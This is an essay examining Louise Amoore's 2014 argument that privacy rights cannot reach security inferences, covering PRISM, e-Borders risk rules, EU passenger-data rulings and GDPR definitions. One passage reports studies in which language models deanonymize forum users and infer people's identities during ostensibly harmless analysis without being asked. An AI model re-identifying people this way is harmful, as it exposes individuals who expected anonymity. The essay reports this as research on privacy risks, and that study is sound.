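# Louise Amoore's "Security and the claim to privacy" and the limits of privacy critique

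## The essay and the surveillance debate of 2013

*Security and the Claim to Privacy* is a five-page essay by Louise Amoore, a British political geographer at Durham University. The journal *International Political Sociology* published it in March 2014, nine months after the first press reports on the documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Amoore argues that the right to privacy gives people little protection against agencies that search large bodies of data for possible future threats, because the agencies analyse links between fragments of many people's data, while privacy rights protect one identifiable person at a time. She still thinks people should go on claiming privacy, even where no court could give them what they ask for.

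Amoore came to privacy from the study of risk. Her 1998 doctoral thesis dealt with states, firms and the restructuring of work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 she turned to security. She wrote about biometric border checks, edited a volume on risk and the war on terror with the political scientist Marieke de Goede, and published an article in 2011 on how security agencies calculate risk from data. In *The politics of possibility* (2013) she examined how governments came to organise themselves around very unlikely but very grave disasters, and traced this way of thinking through risk consulting, computer science, commercial logistics and data visualisation. Much of the theory in the 2014 essay therefore predates Snowden's disclosures, which gave her a public example.

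Scholars in this field use the term preemptive security for practices that act on possible future threats before there is an offence or a known suspect. *Performing preemption* (2014), an article in *Security Dialogue*, describes how preemptive security had become part of routine bureaucratic operations since 2001. It also cites one of the best-known findings of the official US inquiry into the September 11 attacks, that the security services had used too little imagination.

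### The disclosures and the language of balance

In June 2013 the press reported on two classified NSA programmes. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency that later reviewed them, explained the difference in its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014). Under one programme, the NSA collected records of domestic telephone calls in bulk. Under the other, the government collected the contents of calls and emails when it reasonably believed the target was a foreigner outside the United States. PRISM is part of this second programme. The government sends a US internet company a selector, an identifier such as an email address, and the company must hand over the communications sent to or from it. Each year the government certifies which categories of foreign intelligence it wants, and the court that supervises the programme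 approves the categories and the rules for choosing targets, but the government does not have to name the targets to the court.

The telephone programme collected call records on a vast number of people but no conversations, while PRISM collected conversations from chosen accounts. Amoore separates the two less sharply, and her published text introduces call records through the "public debate on the PRISM program".

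President Obama defended both programmes at a news conference on 9 August 2013. According to the official transcript, *The President's News Conference* (2013), he promised reform of the telephone programme, an adversary to argue against the government in the surveillance court, more openness about the legal reasoning, and a review by outside experts. He stressed that the telephone programme did not let the government listen to anyone's calls without a warrant. When a reporter asked why the public should trust him, he replied that the people at the NSA were interested only in preventing attacks. He allowed that people might want to "jigger slightly" the balance between the information the agency could get and the "incremental encroachments on privacy" that came with it.

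Amoore opens with this remark. She quotes it a little loosely, giving "Others may have different ideas" where the transcript has the more conciliatory "people may have better ideas". But Obama does speak of a balance, and that is what she attacks. Weighing security against privacy means estimating how likely a threat is, usually from past events, and comparing that with how much private information the state collects. Amoore holds that the programmes Obama was defending do not work this way. Analysts look for possible connections, including very improbable ones, and a connection among several people's data is not any one person's private information. It is therefore unclear what should count on the privacy side of the balance.

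Obama went on to suggest that engineers might build in safeguards that would prevent snooping regardless of what a government wanted to do. Amoore does not quote this passage, but by the end of the essay her criticism extends to remedies of this kind.

### The forum

The essay appeared in volume 8, issue 1 of the journal as part of a forum, a group of short pieces on one theme. The introduction, *The politics of privacy in the age of preemptive security* (2014), came from the University of Amsterdam and is on pages 100 to 104. Amoore's essay is on pages 108 to 112. Rocco Bellanova, then at the Université Saint-Louis in Brussels, responds to the same theme on pages 112 to 115.

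Bellanova (2014) opens *Data Protection, with Love* with a question adapted from the forum's title: how is one to engage with the politics of privacy in an age of preemptive security?

He answers by starting from data protection law, while Amoore starts from what the analysts are looking for. Unease about framing the debate in terms of privacy was common in the journal that year. In the next issue, Bauman, Bigo, Esteves and colleagues wrote in *After Snowden* (2014) that the debate could not stop at surveillance versus privacy, because diplomacy, democracy and obedience were also at stake.

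### Data, persons and rights

Metadata are data about a communication other than its content. If a woman phones a clinic from a railway station late at night, her words are the content, and the two numbers, the time, the length of the call and her location are metadata. Obama's assurance that nobody was listening in depends on this distinction, so it reassures only people who think the content is the sensitive part.

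A passenger name record (PNR) is the booking data an airline holds on a traveller, such as route, payment method and seat. SAPIENT's policy brief *More Surveillance, more security* (2012) describes how countries outside the European Union (EU) ask European airlines for detailed data on passengers boarding international flights, to prevent terrorism. These requests made PNRs contentious in Europe. The agreement between the EU and the United States provides for depersonalisation after six months, which means masking or removing the fields that identify the traveller while keeping the rest of the record.

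In data protection law, a data subject is the identified or identifiable person whom personal data concern. The law's protections therefore apply to a passenger name record (PNR) but not to a table of how many passengers flew from Brussels to New York each day, which has no data subject.

Lawyers also separate privacy from data protection. Eurozine's *Privacy politics today* describes privacy in the classical liberal sense as a "right to be let alone" by the state. Data protection governs what organisations may do with personal data once they have them. Bellanova borrows a formula from the legal scholars Paul De Hert and Serge Gutwirth, in which privacy secures the "opacity of the individual" and data protection the "transparency and accountability of the powerful". A traveller who relies on privacy can object that the state has no business knowing where she flies. If she relies on data protection,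 she can accept that the record exists and still ask why the agency wants it, how long it will keep it and who oversees its use. She could invoke rules such as purpose limitation, which forbids an organisation to use data for a purpose incompatible with the one it stated when collecting them.

Amoore mentions both bodies of law and mostly treats them together. Both start from a person to whom the data belong, and she objects to that starting point.

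### The argument

Amoore does not number her steps, but her reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Security analytics act on associations, not on complete files about persons. Amoore takes her example from James Clapper, then US Director of National Intelligence, who told a committee hearing in 2011 about an analyst looking for a potential attacker. The analyst knows that the person is between 23 and 28, has lived in Atlanta and has often travelled to Yemen, and wants to search travel, customs and State Department records for a match. There is no name to begin with, and none of the three facts is incriminating. The search depends on their occurring together. Amoore even writes in the manuscript that "incompleteness is a virtue" here, since with only part of the record in view it is harder to assume that any item is innocent. A harmless item can become suspicious later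 because of what analysts find next to it.

2. Privacy rights attach to identifiable persons. Amoore relies on the legal theorist Costas Douzinas, who holds that human rights presuppose a unified and clearly identifiable self which real claimants do not have. The person in the analyst's search is a "dividual", a word Amoore takes from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze for someone broken into separate variables that can be recombined with other people's. She asks whether there could be a right to privacy for the links themselves, between pieces of many people's lives, and leaves the question open.

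3. So protecting personal data leaves the inferences untouched. Once an agency has masked a passenger's name, the journey is no longer traceable to her, but the pattern it belonged to can still go into a rule that software applies to later passengers. Amoore points to three men behind attempted attacks on the United States in 2009 and 2010: Najibullah Zazi, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab and Faisal Shahzad. Analysis of their travel and financial data stopped none of them in advance. Afterwards a review by the US Attorney General described a type of operative, with a British or American passport or visa, who had visited South Asia and returned to the United States within a certain period. Anyone can fit that description. Amoore's name for a risk flag inferred in this way is the "data derivative", by analogy with financial derivatives, whose value is only loosely tied to the underlying asset. Deleting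 or masking the original data does not recall it.

4. The main harms fall on associational life and on politics. An agency could guard everyone's data perfectly, Amoore writes, and the meanings it inferred "would limit life chances" all the same. By associational life she means the ties among people and things that the software reads as signs of risk, along with whatever those ties might have become. She considers the harm to politics perhaps the graver one. Politics exists, on a view she takes from the literary theorist Thomas Keenan, because some questions have no settled answer, and security software promises to compute one. It also hides doubt. A court weighing probabilities might discount an unverified fragment, but once software has combined the fragment with others, its uncertainty is hard to see.

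Amoore concludes that privacy matters more as a claim than as a body of rights, because people can make the claim even when no existing right describes their situation. This conclusion also depends on the premise that the harm falls on politics, which a reader could reject while accepting everything Amoore writes about how the analytics operate.

### Two versions of the text

Amoore's manuscript in Durham University's repository differs from the published essay, and some of the differences affect the argument. Three additions in the published text support the premise that data protection misses the inferences drawn from data. One describes engineers' proposals for systems that analyze each database separately, such as airline records and government watch lists, and pass on only the high-risk scores and positive matches. Privacy appears safe because no owner sees another's full data, yet the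 scores circulate. Another addition discusses what the software industry calls knowledge discovery, in which an algorithm picks out the strongest relationships in the data without a purpose defined at the start. This makes it hard to apply purpose limitation, the rule that data be used only for stated purposes. Amoore also asks whether anyone can meaningfully consent to having their data analyzed in bulk with terabytes of other people's.

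Other changes soften the claims. The manuscript's claim that a complete file on a person is not the aim becomes, in print, a claim that security agencies do not "primarily" seek one. The manuscript describes the links in the data as ones that "are indifferent to the person", but the published essay describes security as something that "appears indifferent". The published essay also drops the word "predictive" from its description of the software that produced 197 leads from PRISM for the British agency GCHQ in 2012.

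Amoore ends the manuscript with the idea that people can claim privacy where the body of rights is inadequate. In the published version, she goes further and argues that these claims matter "even in the face of the impossibility of meaningful juridical redress", because making them exposes how little of an automated security decision anyone can examine and hold to account.

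## What security analytics act on: associations, the dividual and the data derivative

*Security and the claim to privacy* has little detail on how the software works. An earlier article, *Data derivatives* (Amoore, 2011), has more. It draws on interviews with people who designed and ran border security systems, mainly e-Borders, a British programme that gave travellers entering or leaving the country a risk score or flag.

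### Rules and flags

An association rule has the form "if these items occur together, then flag". The items can be ordinary details such as a method of payment, a route and a seat number. Whoever writes the rule has noticed that they tend to occur together in the cases that matter, and does not need to know why. *Data Mining and Homeland Security*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, similarly notes that data mining can find connections between variables without showing that one causes another. Amoore gives examples of such rules: if a passenger has been to Pakistan before, stayed more than three months and is flying on a ticket that someone else paid for, detain him; if two passengers' tickets were bought with one credit card but they are sitting apart, question them.

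An offline team of software designers and police, customs, immigration and counter-terrorism officers writes the rules. They argue over details such as what age range fits the drug couriers' route, and whether the seating pattern matters if the ticket is one way. The border guard doesn't hear these arguments. She sees a flag on a screen, and the designers wanted the display to automate her response.

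Much of the team's work is turning experience into code. One e-Borders official described a customs officer who could look at a long journey through several sea ports, paid for in cash, and recognise a contract seaman going home. The official wanted software to make the same judgement. Politics also influences the code. After the London bombings of July 2005, the British prime minister asked for the e-Borders trial to cover flights from Pakistan, and the British citizen of Pakistani origin became a category in the rules.

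One rule flagged travellers with one-way tickets that a third party had bought less than five days before departure. It produced clusters of false alarms around ski routes, because insurers had bought such tickets to fly injured skiers home. The team added particular flight routes to the rule to account for these cases. Amoore comments that a false alarm never counts simply as an error in such a system, because the team can use it to refine the rule. The bookings of travellers who were never flagged are also useful, because they show what normal travel looks like.

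### A worked example

Suppose 1,000,000 people travel in a year and 10 of them are wanted. The base rate, or the chance that a traveller picked at random is wanted, is 0.001%. Suppose also that a rule matches 2,000 travellers, including 8 of the 10. Its hit rate is 8 ÷ 2,000, or 0.4%, which is 400 times the base rate. Data miners call the hit rate the rule's confidence and the multiple its lift. The rule is very good by that measure, but it also flags 1,992 innocent people and misses two wanted ones.

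Suppose next that 900 of the innocent people are on ski routes and none of the 8 wanted travellers are. The team excludes those routes.

| | Rule as first written | Ski routes excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers matched | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Wanted travellers among them | 8 | 8 |
| Hit rate | 0.4% | 0.73% |
| Multiple of the base rate | 400 | 727 |
| Innocent travellers flagged | 1,992 | 1,092 |

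None of this required names. The team has to know which past records belonged to wanted people, but a column of ones and zeros would be enough. The improvement came entirely from the 900 people on ski routes, whose bookings now affect who else gets stopped.

### The derivative and the dividual

The resulting flag or score is Amoore's data derivative. In finance, a derivative lets traders split an asset into attributes and trade those without trading the asset, as when someone bets on the price of wheat without owning any. Similarly, an officer can act on a risk score without holding the bookings behind it, which the agency may already have discarded. One designer described the job as discarding any item that did not help with the decision. For this reason, Amoore doubted that much had changed when the number of PNR fields sent to the United States fell from 34 to 19.

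The comparison with financial derivatives works better for how easily a risk flag can travel than for how loosely it relates to its source, because the data derivative may be the looser of the two. The contract for a wheat future ties its payout to the price of wheat. In Amoore's own example, American subprime mortgages, traders could ignore rising foreclosures for a while, but what they traded was still linked to the houses. A risk flag has no settlement date, and if a guard turns a traveller away, nobody finds out whether she would have done anything.

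Suppose a woman's brother buys her a one-way ticket three days before she flies. The third-party payment, the one-way fare and the three-day gap are parts of her as a dividual, Deleuze's term for a divided person. The software compares them with the same details about strangers. The association rule is the instruction to flag that combination, and the data derivative is the resulting red mark beside her booking.

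Amoore sometimes writes of the derivative "persisting" in the refining of rules, which conflates the output with the rule that produced it. The difference matters because only the output, a flag, concerns a particular person.

### Possibility and probability

Amoore contrasts this with calculating probability, as an insurer does when it uses counts of past events to price future risk. Security software, in her account, acts on what is merely possible, regardless of whether the feared event ever happens.

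The worked example makes this hard to accept as it stands. A hit rate of 0.4% is an ordinary probability, the share of people matching the rule who turn out to be wanted. The e-Borders team itself discussed whether a risk score above 50% was a useful indicator at a given time of day. When the false alarms on ski routes came in, the team adjusted the rule, much as an insurer adjusts a premium when claims differ from its forecast. Acting on a 0.4% chance doesn't mean giving up on probability either. If the possible harm is grave enough and a stop is a small enough burden, at least for the state, an ordinary cost-benefit calculation will favour stopping people who are almost certainly innocent.

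Her contrast works better as a complaint about evidence. Estimating frequencies requires cases, and while the invented rule was based on ten wanted travellers, a rule meant to catch airline bombers has very few to draw on, and they differ from one another. In *The Abdulmutallab Dots that Should Have Been Connected*, about the attempt to blow up a flight to Detroit in December 2009, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that analysts can number the dots only after the fact. With so few cases, the offline team has to fill in the rule from intuition, yet the score on the guard's screen looks as exact as one based on a million insurance claims. The probabilities are badly founded, which is a serious fault but not evidence of another kind of reasoning.

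Agencies can also get round the shortage of past attackers by looking for whatever departs from the rest of the data, which requires no examples of attackers. In *Governing others*, Aradau and Blanke (2017) argue that security agencies now produce the "other" as an anomaly (an isolated dot, a sudden spike or an odd node in a network), and that this differs from older ideas of the enemy or the abnormal person. The search for anomalies is still statistical, but it measures how unusual something is, and unusual behaviour need not be dangerous.

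### The analyst who was looking for George

Amoore attributes the passage about the traveller from Atlanta to James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, at a joint hearing. But the passage does not appear in *Statement for the Record* (Clapper, 2011), his written evidence to the joint hearing of 13 September. His predecessor, Dennis Blair, wrote it for a Senate hearing on 19 May, in *Prepared Statement of Dennis C. Blair* (2011). The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Ten Years After 9/11* (2011) lists Blair as the former director at that hearing.

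Getting the speaker wrong does little harm to the argument, but the words missing from the quotation do more. In Blair's version, the analyst already knows that the potential attacker's first name is George, and wants to search the databases for "George's full name, current location" and anything else suspicious he has done. Amoore's quotation omits the first name without marking the gap and replaces the purpose of the search with an ellipsis. With both restored, the analyst is trying to fully identify one particular man whom he can already partly identify.

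Fragments do matter in Blair's example, since age, city and travel history narrow the search. But he wrote that analysts could so far run only some of these searches, that many were very complicated, and that the algorithms were inadequate for the volume of data.

In her other example from counter-terrorism, Amoore says analysts drew a general profile from the data of Zazi, Abdulmutallab and Shahzad after their attempted attacks.

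Blair's description is very similar, but his order of events is different. In the spring of 2009, working from fragmentary intelligence, he warned policymakers about operatives with American passports or visas who had trained in South Asia and returned. The agencies identified the three men only when the men attempted their attacks. If this warning is the source of the profile, nobody derived the profile from the three men's data. The profile also fits some of them better than others, since Blair links the failure to spot Abdulmutallab to threats from Yemen.

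Early in 2010, according to Blair, the Department of Homeland Security developed programmes that used partial intelligence of this sort to guide screening at border entry points. These programmes are better evidence for Amoore's argument than her own version of events, because officials built the checks around a description without any names.

### What the 197 were

Amoore treats GCHQ's 197 PRISM "leads" as persons of interest who came to attention after software had processed large volumes of data. The leaked NSA slides, *PRISM (US-984XN) Based Reporting* (2012), instead list how many intelligence reports each office issued using PRISM material between June 2011 and May 2012. GCHQ issued 197, about 2% of its 11,257 reports in that period, and 170 of those 197 relied on PRISM alone.

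The NSA slide *Olympics Support* (2012) gives some sense of how few reports GCHQ wrote relative to the traffic it received. Shortly before the London Games, GCHQ was using PRISM to follow 256 selectors. It received 11,431 "cuts", or extracts, of the traffic in one week, and had written four reports in about six weeks.

Amoore also writes that most of the filtering takes place before there are any named individuals or lists, but PRISM collection begins with a selector, such as an email address. An email address is not a legal name, but it identifies one account. The NSA had 45,406 selectors under collection in September 2012.

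After the leaks, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees Britain's intelligence agencies, investigated GCHQ's use of the programme. Its *Statement on GCHQ's Alleged Interception of Communications under the US PRISM Programme*, from July 2013, describes access under PRISM as "specific and targeted" and rejects the claim that it was broad data mining. The committee had seen lists of monitored people who were British or believed to be in Britain, every selector on which GCHQ had requested information about them, the warrants, and a number of reports that it chose itself. It found that GCHQ had not circumvented the law. But the committee was examining legality, and its statement does not explain how a given address first came to anyone's notice.

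Amoore could still reply that analytics helped to choose the selectors, and some evidence supports this. The Intercept (2014) reported that during the Olympics GCHQ also received large volumes of metadata from GHOSTMACHINE, an NSA database with hundreds of billions of entries, and that in 2013 GCHQ still wanted "unsupervised access" to data the NSA had collected. Statewatch's *New 'revealed documents' from freesnowden.is on 2012 London Olympics* describes a June 2012 presentation, "Identifier Lead Triage", on ways of filtering very large datasets in that system, with the Olympics as its case study. So software may well have filtered many people's metadata before anyone chose an address to follow. But none of these sources connects the filtering to the 197 reports, so the reports are poor evidence for the essay's claims about predictive analytics.

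The NSA's bulk telephone records would have been a better example for Amoore, since the agency could search them for links. Even then, the example would have supported a point about the programme's reach more than its success. An analysis in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record discusses the Zazi case. It judged the bulk phone records to be of marginal value and the internet collection under Section 702, the law behind PRISM, to be effective.

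### From fragments back to names

Amoore argues that an analyst does not need to know who someone is, only what that person means in relation to possible associations. Her interviewees were less sure. One told her that the analysis used to refine rules was completely anonymous, then took it back, saying that the team knew a great deal about the person and "We just don't know their name yet". Names also mattered in the Detroit case. Amoore notes that Abdulmutallab's name was already on a watchlist, and Schneier mentions reports that the State Department missed an alert because the name was misspelled.

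Recent experiments with language models make it even harder to separate a pattern from a person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn pages in their profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of what remained to a model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, so about 90% of the names it gave were right.

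In a larger test, the team started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts in a pool of about 89,000. When set so that 99% of its answers were right, the method found 45.1% of the matching accounts. An older technique, which other researchers had used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1% when adapted to the same task. The clues were mostly things that many people share, such as a job history, a place or an interest. Lermen and colleagues think the models add little to what a skilled investigator could find, but do the work far more cheaply.

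These figures probably overstate how well the method works, as the researchers acknowledge. This is because people who link their accounts to their real names are not hiding, and everyone the team searched for was in the pool. When the team tried to match Reddit users' comments in a general film forum with their comments in smaller ones, it found only 2.8% of users at the same 99% standard. The method found far more users when it had more material to compare. At a 90% standard, it found 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

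The team also tried the model on interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted and published. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the model identified 9, as far as the researchers could verify, and got two wrong.

Models are less reliable at inferring some traits. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) reports a test in which four models read 50 posts by each user and guessed the user's occupation and interests. Gemini did best. GPT-4o and DeepSeek could identify broad occupational groups but did worse on narrower ones, and Llama did worst throughout. A security rule that depended on a precise occupation would be affected by those mistakes.

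*AgentDoxx* (2026), a paper on re-identifying anonymised text, cites a finding by Ko and colleagues that models can infer identity during ostensibly harmless analysis, without being instructed to. With enough fragments, a dividual can become an individual again, and a right to privacy can then protect that person. But this doesn't help the people on ski routes in the worked example, because the offline team can keep using their bookings without ever identifying them.

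## Whether rights over personal data can reach inferences

In the worked example, a team uses skiers' bookings to refine a rule without the skiers ever finding out, and the people stopped under that rule never learn why. In *Security and the claim to privacy*, Amoore considers five protections that either group might try, most of them in only a sentence or two, and thinks all five fail.

### The five safeguards

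The EU-US agreement on passenger records requires them to be depersonalised after six months. In Amoore's view this "scarcely matters", because the team can write and refine its rules without names. Depersonalisation does make it harder for an official to look up an old journey by name, but the agreement lets US officials restore the masked fields for a particular case or threat.

The right to be forgotten lets a person have an organisation erase data about her. Amoore associates it with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, whose book *Delete* (2009) argued that digital records should expire. She replies that by the time anyone deletes a record, what the agency inferred from it has already moved elsewhere. The worked example supports her. If one innocent skier has her booking erased, the rule's hit rate goes from 8 in 2,000 to 8 in 1,999, still 0.4%. If all 900 do so before the team notices the cluster,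 the recorded hit rate rises to 0.73%. The rule then looks nearly twice as good as it is, the team has no reason to exempt ski routes, and the software flags the next winter's injured skiers too.

Amoore thinks purpose limitation fails because knowledge discovery starts without a purpose. An airline records who paid for a ticket so that it can sell the ticket. It could not have named the later use, because nobody yet knew that third-party payment would matter. An agency can also get round the rule in an easier way, which Amoore doesn't discuss, by stating a purpose so broad that almost any analysis fits it, such as "preventing terrorism".

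Amoore has good reason to doubt that consent to bulk analysis can be meaningful. The person agreeing can't foresee what the software will infer, and refusing does little to protect her, because an agency can still apply a rule built from other people's records to her. But border agencies seldom ask for consent. The law obliges airlines to hand over passenger records, so a traveller who objects can only choose not to fly. Consent matters more when the data come from a commercial source, such as location records that a phone app collects and a government later buys.

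Amoore takes the last safeguard, the system in which separate databases share only risk scores and matches, from the computer scientists Rakesh Agrawal and Ramakrishnan Srikant, who in 1994 had published one of the standard methods for finding association rules. In the case of the woman whose brother bought her ticket, the airline's system reports a high score for her booking, the border agency's system reports no match on its watchlist, and a third system combines the two results and puts a red mark beside her name. A guard still takes her aside, even though the data stayed confidential as designed, with the airline never learning whether she is on a watchlist and the border agency never learning who paid.

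### The person at the end of the rule

A general objection to all this is that a flag does nothing until an official applies it to a particular person, who has a name, a passport and legal rights. However many strangers' records went into the rule, the result is a statement about one traveller, and European law can treat it as one. The law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. The red mark relates to the woman in all three ways, so in principle she can ask to see it, dispute it and have a person reconsider it.

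Amoore has two good replies. The first is that the woman can contest the flag only after it exists, and she may not know to do so if she takes the guard's questions for a routine check. The second is that each challenge deals with only one flag. If all 1,992 innocent travellers in the worked example cleared their names, the rule could still flag others next year. But these replies show only that individual complaints are a poor way to correct a rule, not that the law has no other way to do it.

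Bellanova's contribution to the forum suggests that data protection exists to hold the powerful to account. If so, an agency can owe duties even if no traveller complains, and a regulator can ask to see the rule itself. This answers Amoore better than a defence of privacy would, because her second premise, that the right belongs to an identifiable person, does not apply to a regulator's power to inspect the files.

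Yang and Yan (2026), in *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation*, take a similar view. They compare data protection to the regulation of public utilities, and want it to rely less on individual control and more on institutional accountability, independent oversight and public participation in monitoring. They also give evidence that treating privacy and data protection law together, as Amoore mostly does, causes practical problems. Chinese courts have dismissed many data protection cases because the data had nothing to do with privacy, and some national courts in Europe have declined to apply data protection rules where they saw no explicit infringement of privacy.

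Bellanova later became more cautious. In *‘Data protection thinking’*, he writes that data protection can help people question a security practice but can also "legitimize, influence and smooth" its design. His example is the EU's own passenger data programme. Depersonalisation fits this description well, because it addresses an objection about old records while the collection of new ones continues.

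### The 2022 ruling on passenger data

Because of that programme, the EU's highest court also had to consider how far the law reaches into the rules themselves. A 2016 directive, adopted two years after Amoore's essay, requires airlines to send passenger records to national units, which compare them with databases and with criteria chosen in advance. In July 2017 the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* explains that Belgium allows associations to challenge a statute directly, without any affected person taking part. So nobody had to prove that a system had flagged her, which would have been almost impossible. The Belgian Constitutional Court sent ten questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

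The Court of Justice upheld the directive in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19. The digital rights network EDRi regretted that decision in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022). But the judges read the directive so narrowly that much of the existing practice had to change. According to the Court's press release, a state may extend the system to flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat, present or foreseeable.

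The judges also shortened the time that states may keep most passengers' records. The directive had required national units to mask the records after six months and keep them for five years in all. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, reported in *Court ruling on passenger data* that states may not in principle keep the data of passengers on flights to and from countries outside the EU beyond six months. The exception is passengers whom objective evidence connects with terrorism or serious crime. For all others, deletion replaces the masking that Amoore had dismissed.

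The part about criteria bears most directly on her argument. The directive calls them "pre-determined". According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, the Court took this to mean that national units may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review". The Court was also concerned that if nobody can work out why a program produced a match, the passenger can't tell whether to challenge it and may lose the right to an effective remedy.

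An official must check each match individually before anyone acts on it. The Court had reason to insist on this, because such checks in 2018 and 2019 had found that at least five out of six matches were wrong. A passenger must also be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to sue, even if the authorities don't show her the criteria at that stage. If she sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the program.

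All this is hard to reconcile with the premise that protecting personal data does not affect inferences. The Court relied on rights to privacy and data protection to regulate who may write a rule, how it may change and who must be able to inspect it. The judges ruled out something close to knowledge discovery in Amoore's sense, where the algorithm determines what is of interest.

The judgment would leave much of what Amoore described in place, though. The offline team at e-Borders wrote and revised its rules by hand, so its methods would satisfy the requirement of human review. The wording may also permit a model that engineers train once, freeze and check before use, although the remarks on opacity count against a model that its makers can't explain. The records of people under no suspicion remain available for six months, and a rule refined using those records can stay in use after that.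 The judgment also concerns the EU's own directive and does not bind American officials who receive passenger data under the separate agreement.

### Rights to better inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and the philosopher of technology Brent Mittelstadt proposed to regulate inferences explicitly. They thought European law gave people much more control over the data used in an analysis than over its conclusions. One of their examples was a 2014 case about residence permits, in which the Court of Justice held that an official's legal analysis of an application was not itself the applicant's personal data. The Court also took the view that data protection law was not meant to ensure that officials made good decisions.

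Their right would cover "high-risk" inferences, which are hard to verify and either invade privacy or damage a reputation. Before drawing one, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The affected person could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

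The proposal would require the team behind the one-way ticket rule to defend its use of third-party payment, which penalises people whose families buy their tickets. The reliability test is harder to apply because the rule does 400 times better than chance but is wrong about 99.6% of the people it flags, and someone would have to decide which figure matters. Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote mainly about private companies, and a security agency would probably ask for an exemption. Even so, their proposal is a counterexample to the view that a right must stop at the data, since it is an individual right that regulates inferences.

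In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily. Before that, SCHUFA could say that it only calculated the score and the bank made the decision. Systems that share only risk scores separate calculation from decision in much the same way. The ruling does not directly govern police or border screening, for which the EU has separate data protection rules, but it shows that the law can still cover a calculation when someone else makes the decision.

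Other theorists begin with the links between people, which Amoore doubted any right could cover. Salomé Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) distinguishes a person's "vertical" relation to the organisation that collects her data from her "horizontal" relations to people who resemble her in some relevant way. Data about one person are valuable largely because they help an organisation predict and influence others. This year's injured skiers, for example, stand in a horizontal relation to next year's. Giving each skier more control over her own data would not help much, because her decision would also affect people who had no say in it. Viljoen argues for democratic institutions that decide collectively which uses of data are legitimate.

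This is close to Amoore's diagnosis, and it gives an answer to the question she leaves open of whether there could be a privacy of the dividual. Amoore makes a political claim here, while Viljoen wants institutions with power over data.

Accounts of group privacy would instead protect the group itself, which works reasonably well for a religious minority or a village but badly for people whose only common trait is that someone else bought them a one-way ticket less than five days before departure. These people don't know they are a group and have no representative, and the group may disappear the next time the team edits the rule. Viljoen's version avoids this difficulty because an institution can regulate a kind of data use without first finding everyone it affects.

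### What counts as personal data in 2026

European protections still depend on whether data are personal. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, the difficult case is pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name and someone keeps the key linking the two.

The leading judgment is EDPS v SRB, of 4 September 2025, which arose from the 2017 failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions, found that the Board should have told people about the sharing. As the law firm Jones Day explains in *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the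 Court held that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them, but that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for the recipient. The duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects the data, so the Board was bound by it whether or not Deloitte could identify who had written the comments.

The Court of Justice has upheld a relative approach to personal data, under which the same file can be personal data for one organisation and not for another (Chiara, 2025, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*). An agency that can restore the names is still handling personal data, so depersonalisation is a weaker excuse than it may appear. But a contractor with no realistic means of identifying anyone could look for patterns in the file without owing the passengers any duties under data protection law. This partly confirms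 Amoore's worry about fragments of data moving between databases.

In November 2025 the European Commission tried to write a version of this approach into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. It proposed adding three sentences to the definition of personal data, as Millendorf describes in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. Under the proposal, data would not have counted as personal merely because someone could use them to identify a person. Data protection authorities objected that this would narrow the definition significantly.

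The member states rejected the change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that their October 2026 negotiating position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot begin until the Parliament settles its own position, so the existing definition and the 2025 judgment both apply for now.

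The most detailed guidance on inferences is still a draft. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in July, and its consultation page invited comments until 30 October. One of the draft's tests for anonymous data is that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from them. In *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), the law firm Van Bael & Bellis gives the example of a company that reports a total salary of €550,000 for its six engineers and €480,000 for the five of them on one team. Anyone can subtract one total from the other and learn that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

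According to the law firm Lewis Silkin in *Schrödinger's data* (2026), general inferences are allowed, but an inference is a problem if it relates to a single identifiable individual, could affect that person's rights and interests, and relies on their actual data rather than general knowledge. An inference that meets all three conditions does not automatically make the data personal, because an organisation must still ask whether identification is realistically possible.

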